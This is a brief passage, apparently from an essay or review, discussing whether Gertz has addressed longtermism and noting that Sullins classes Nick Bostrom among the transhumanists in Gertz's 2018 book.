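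Gertz also seems to have said nothing in public about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. His 2018 book discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Sullins lists Bostrom among the book's transhumanists, and someone can object to transhumanism without objecting to concern for future generations.
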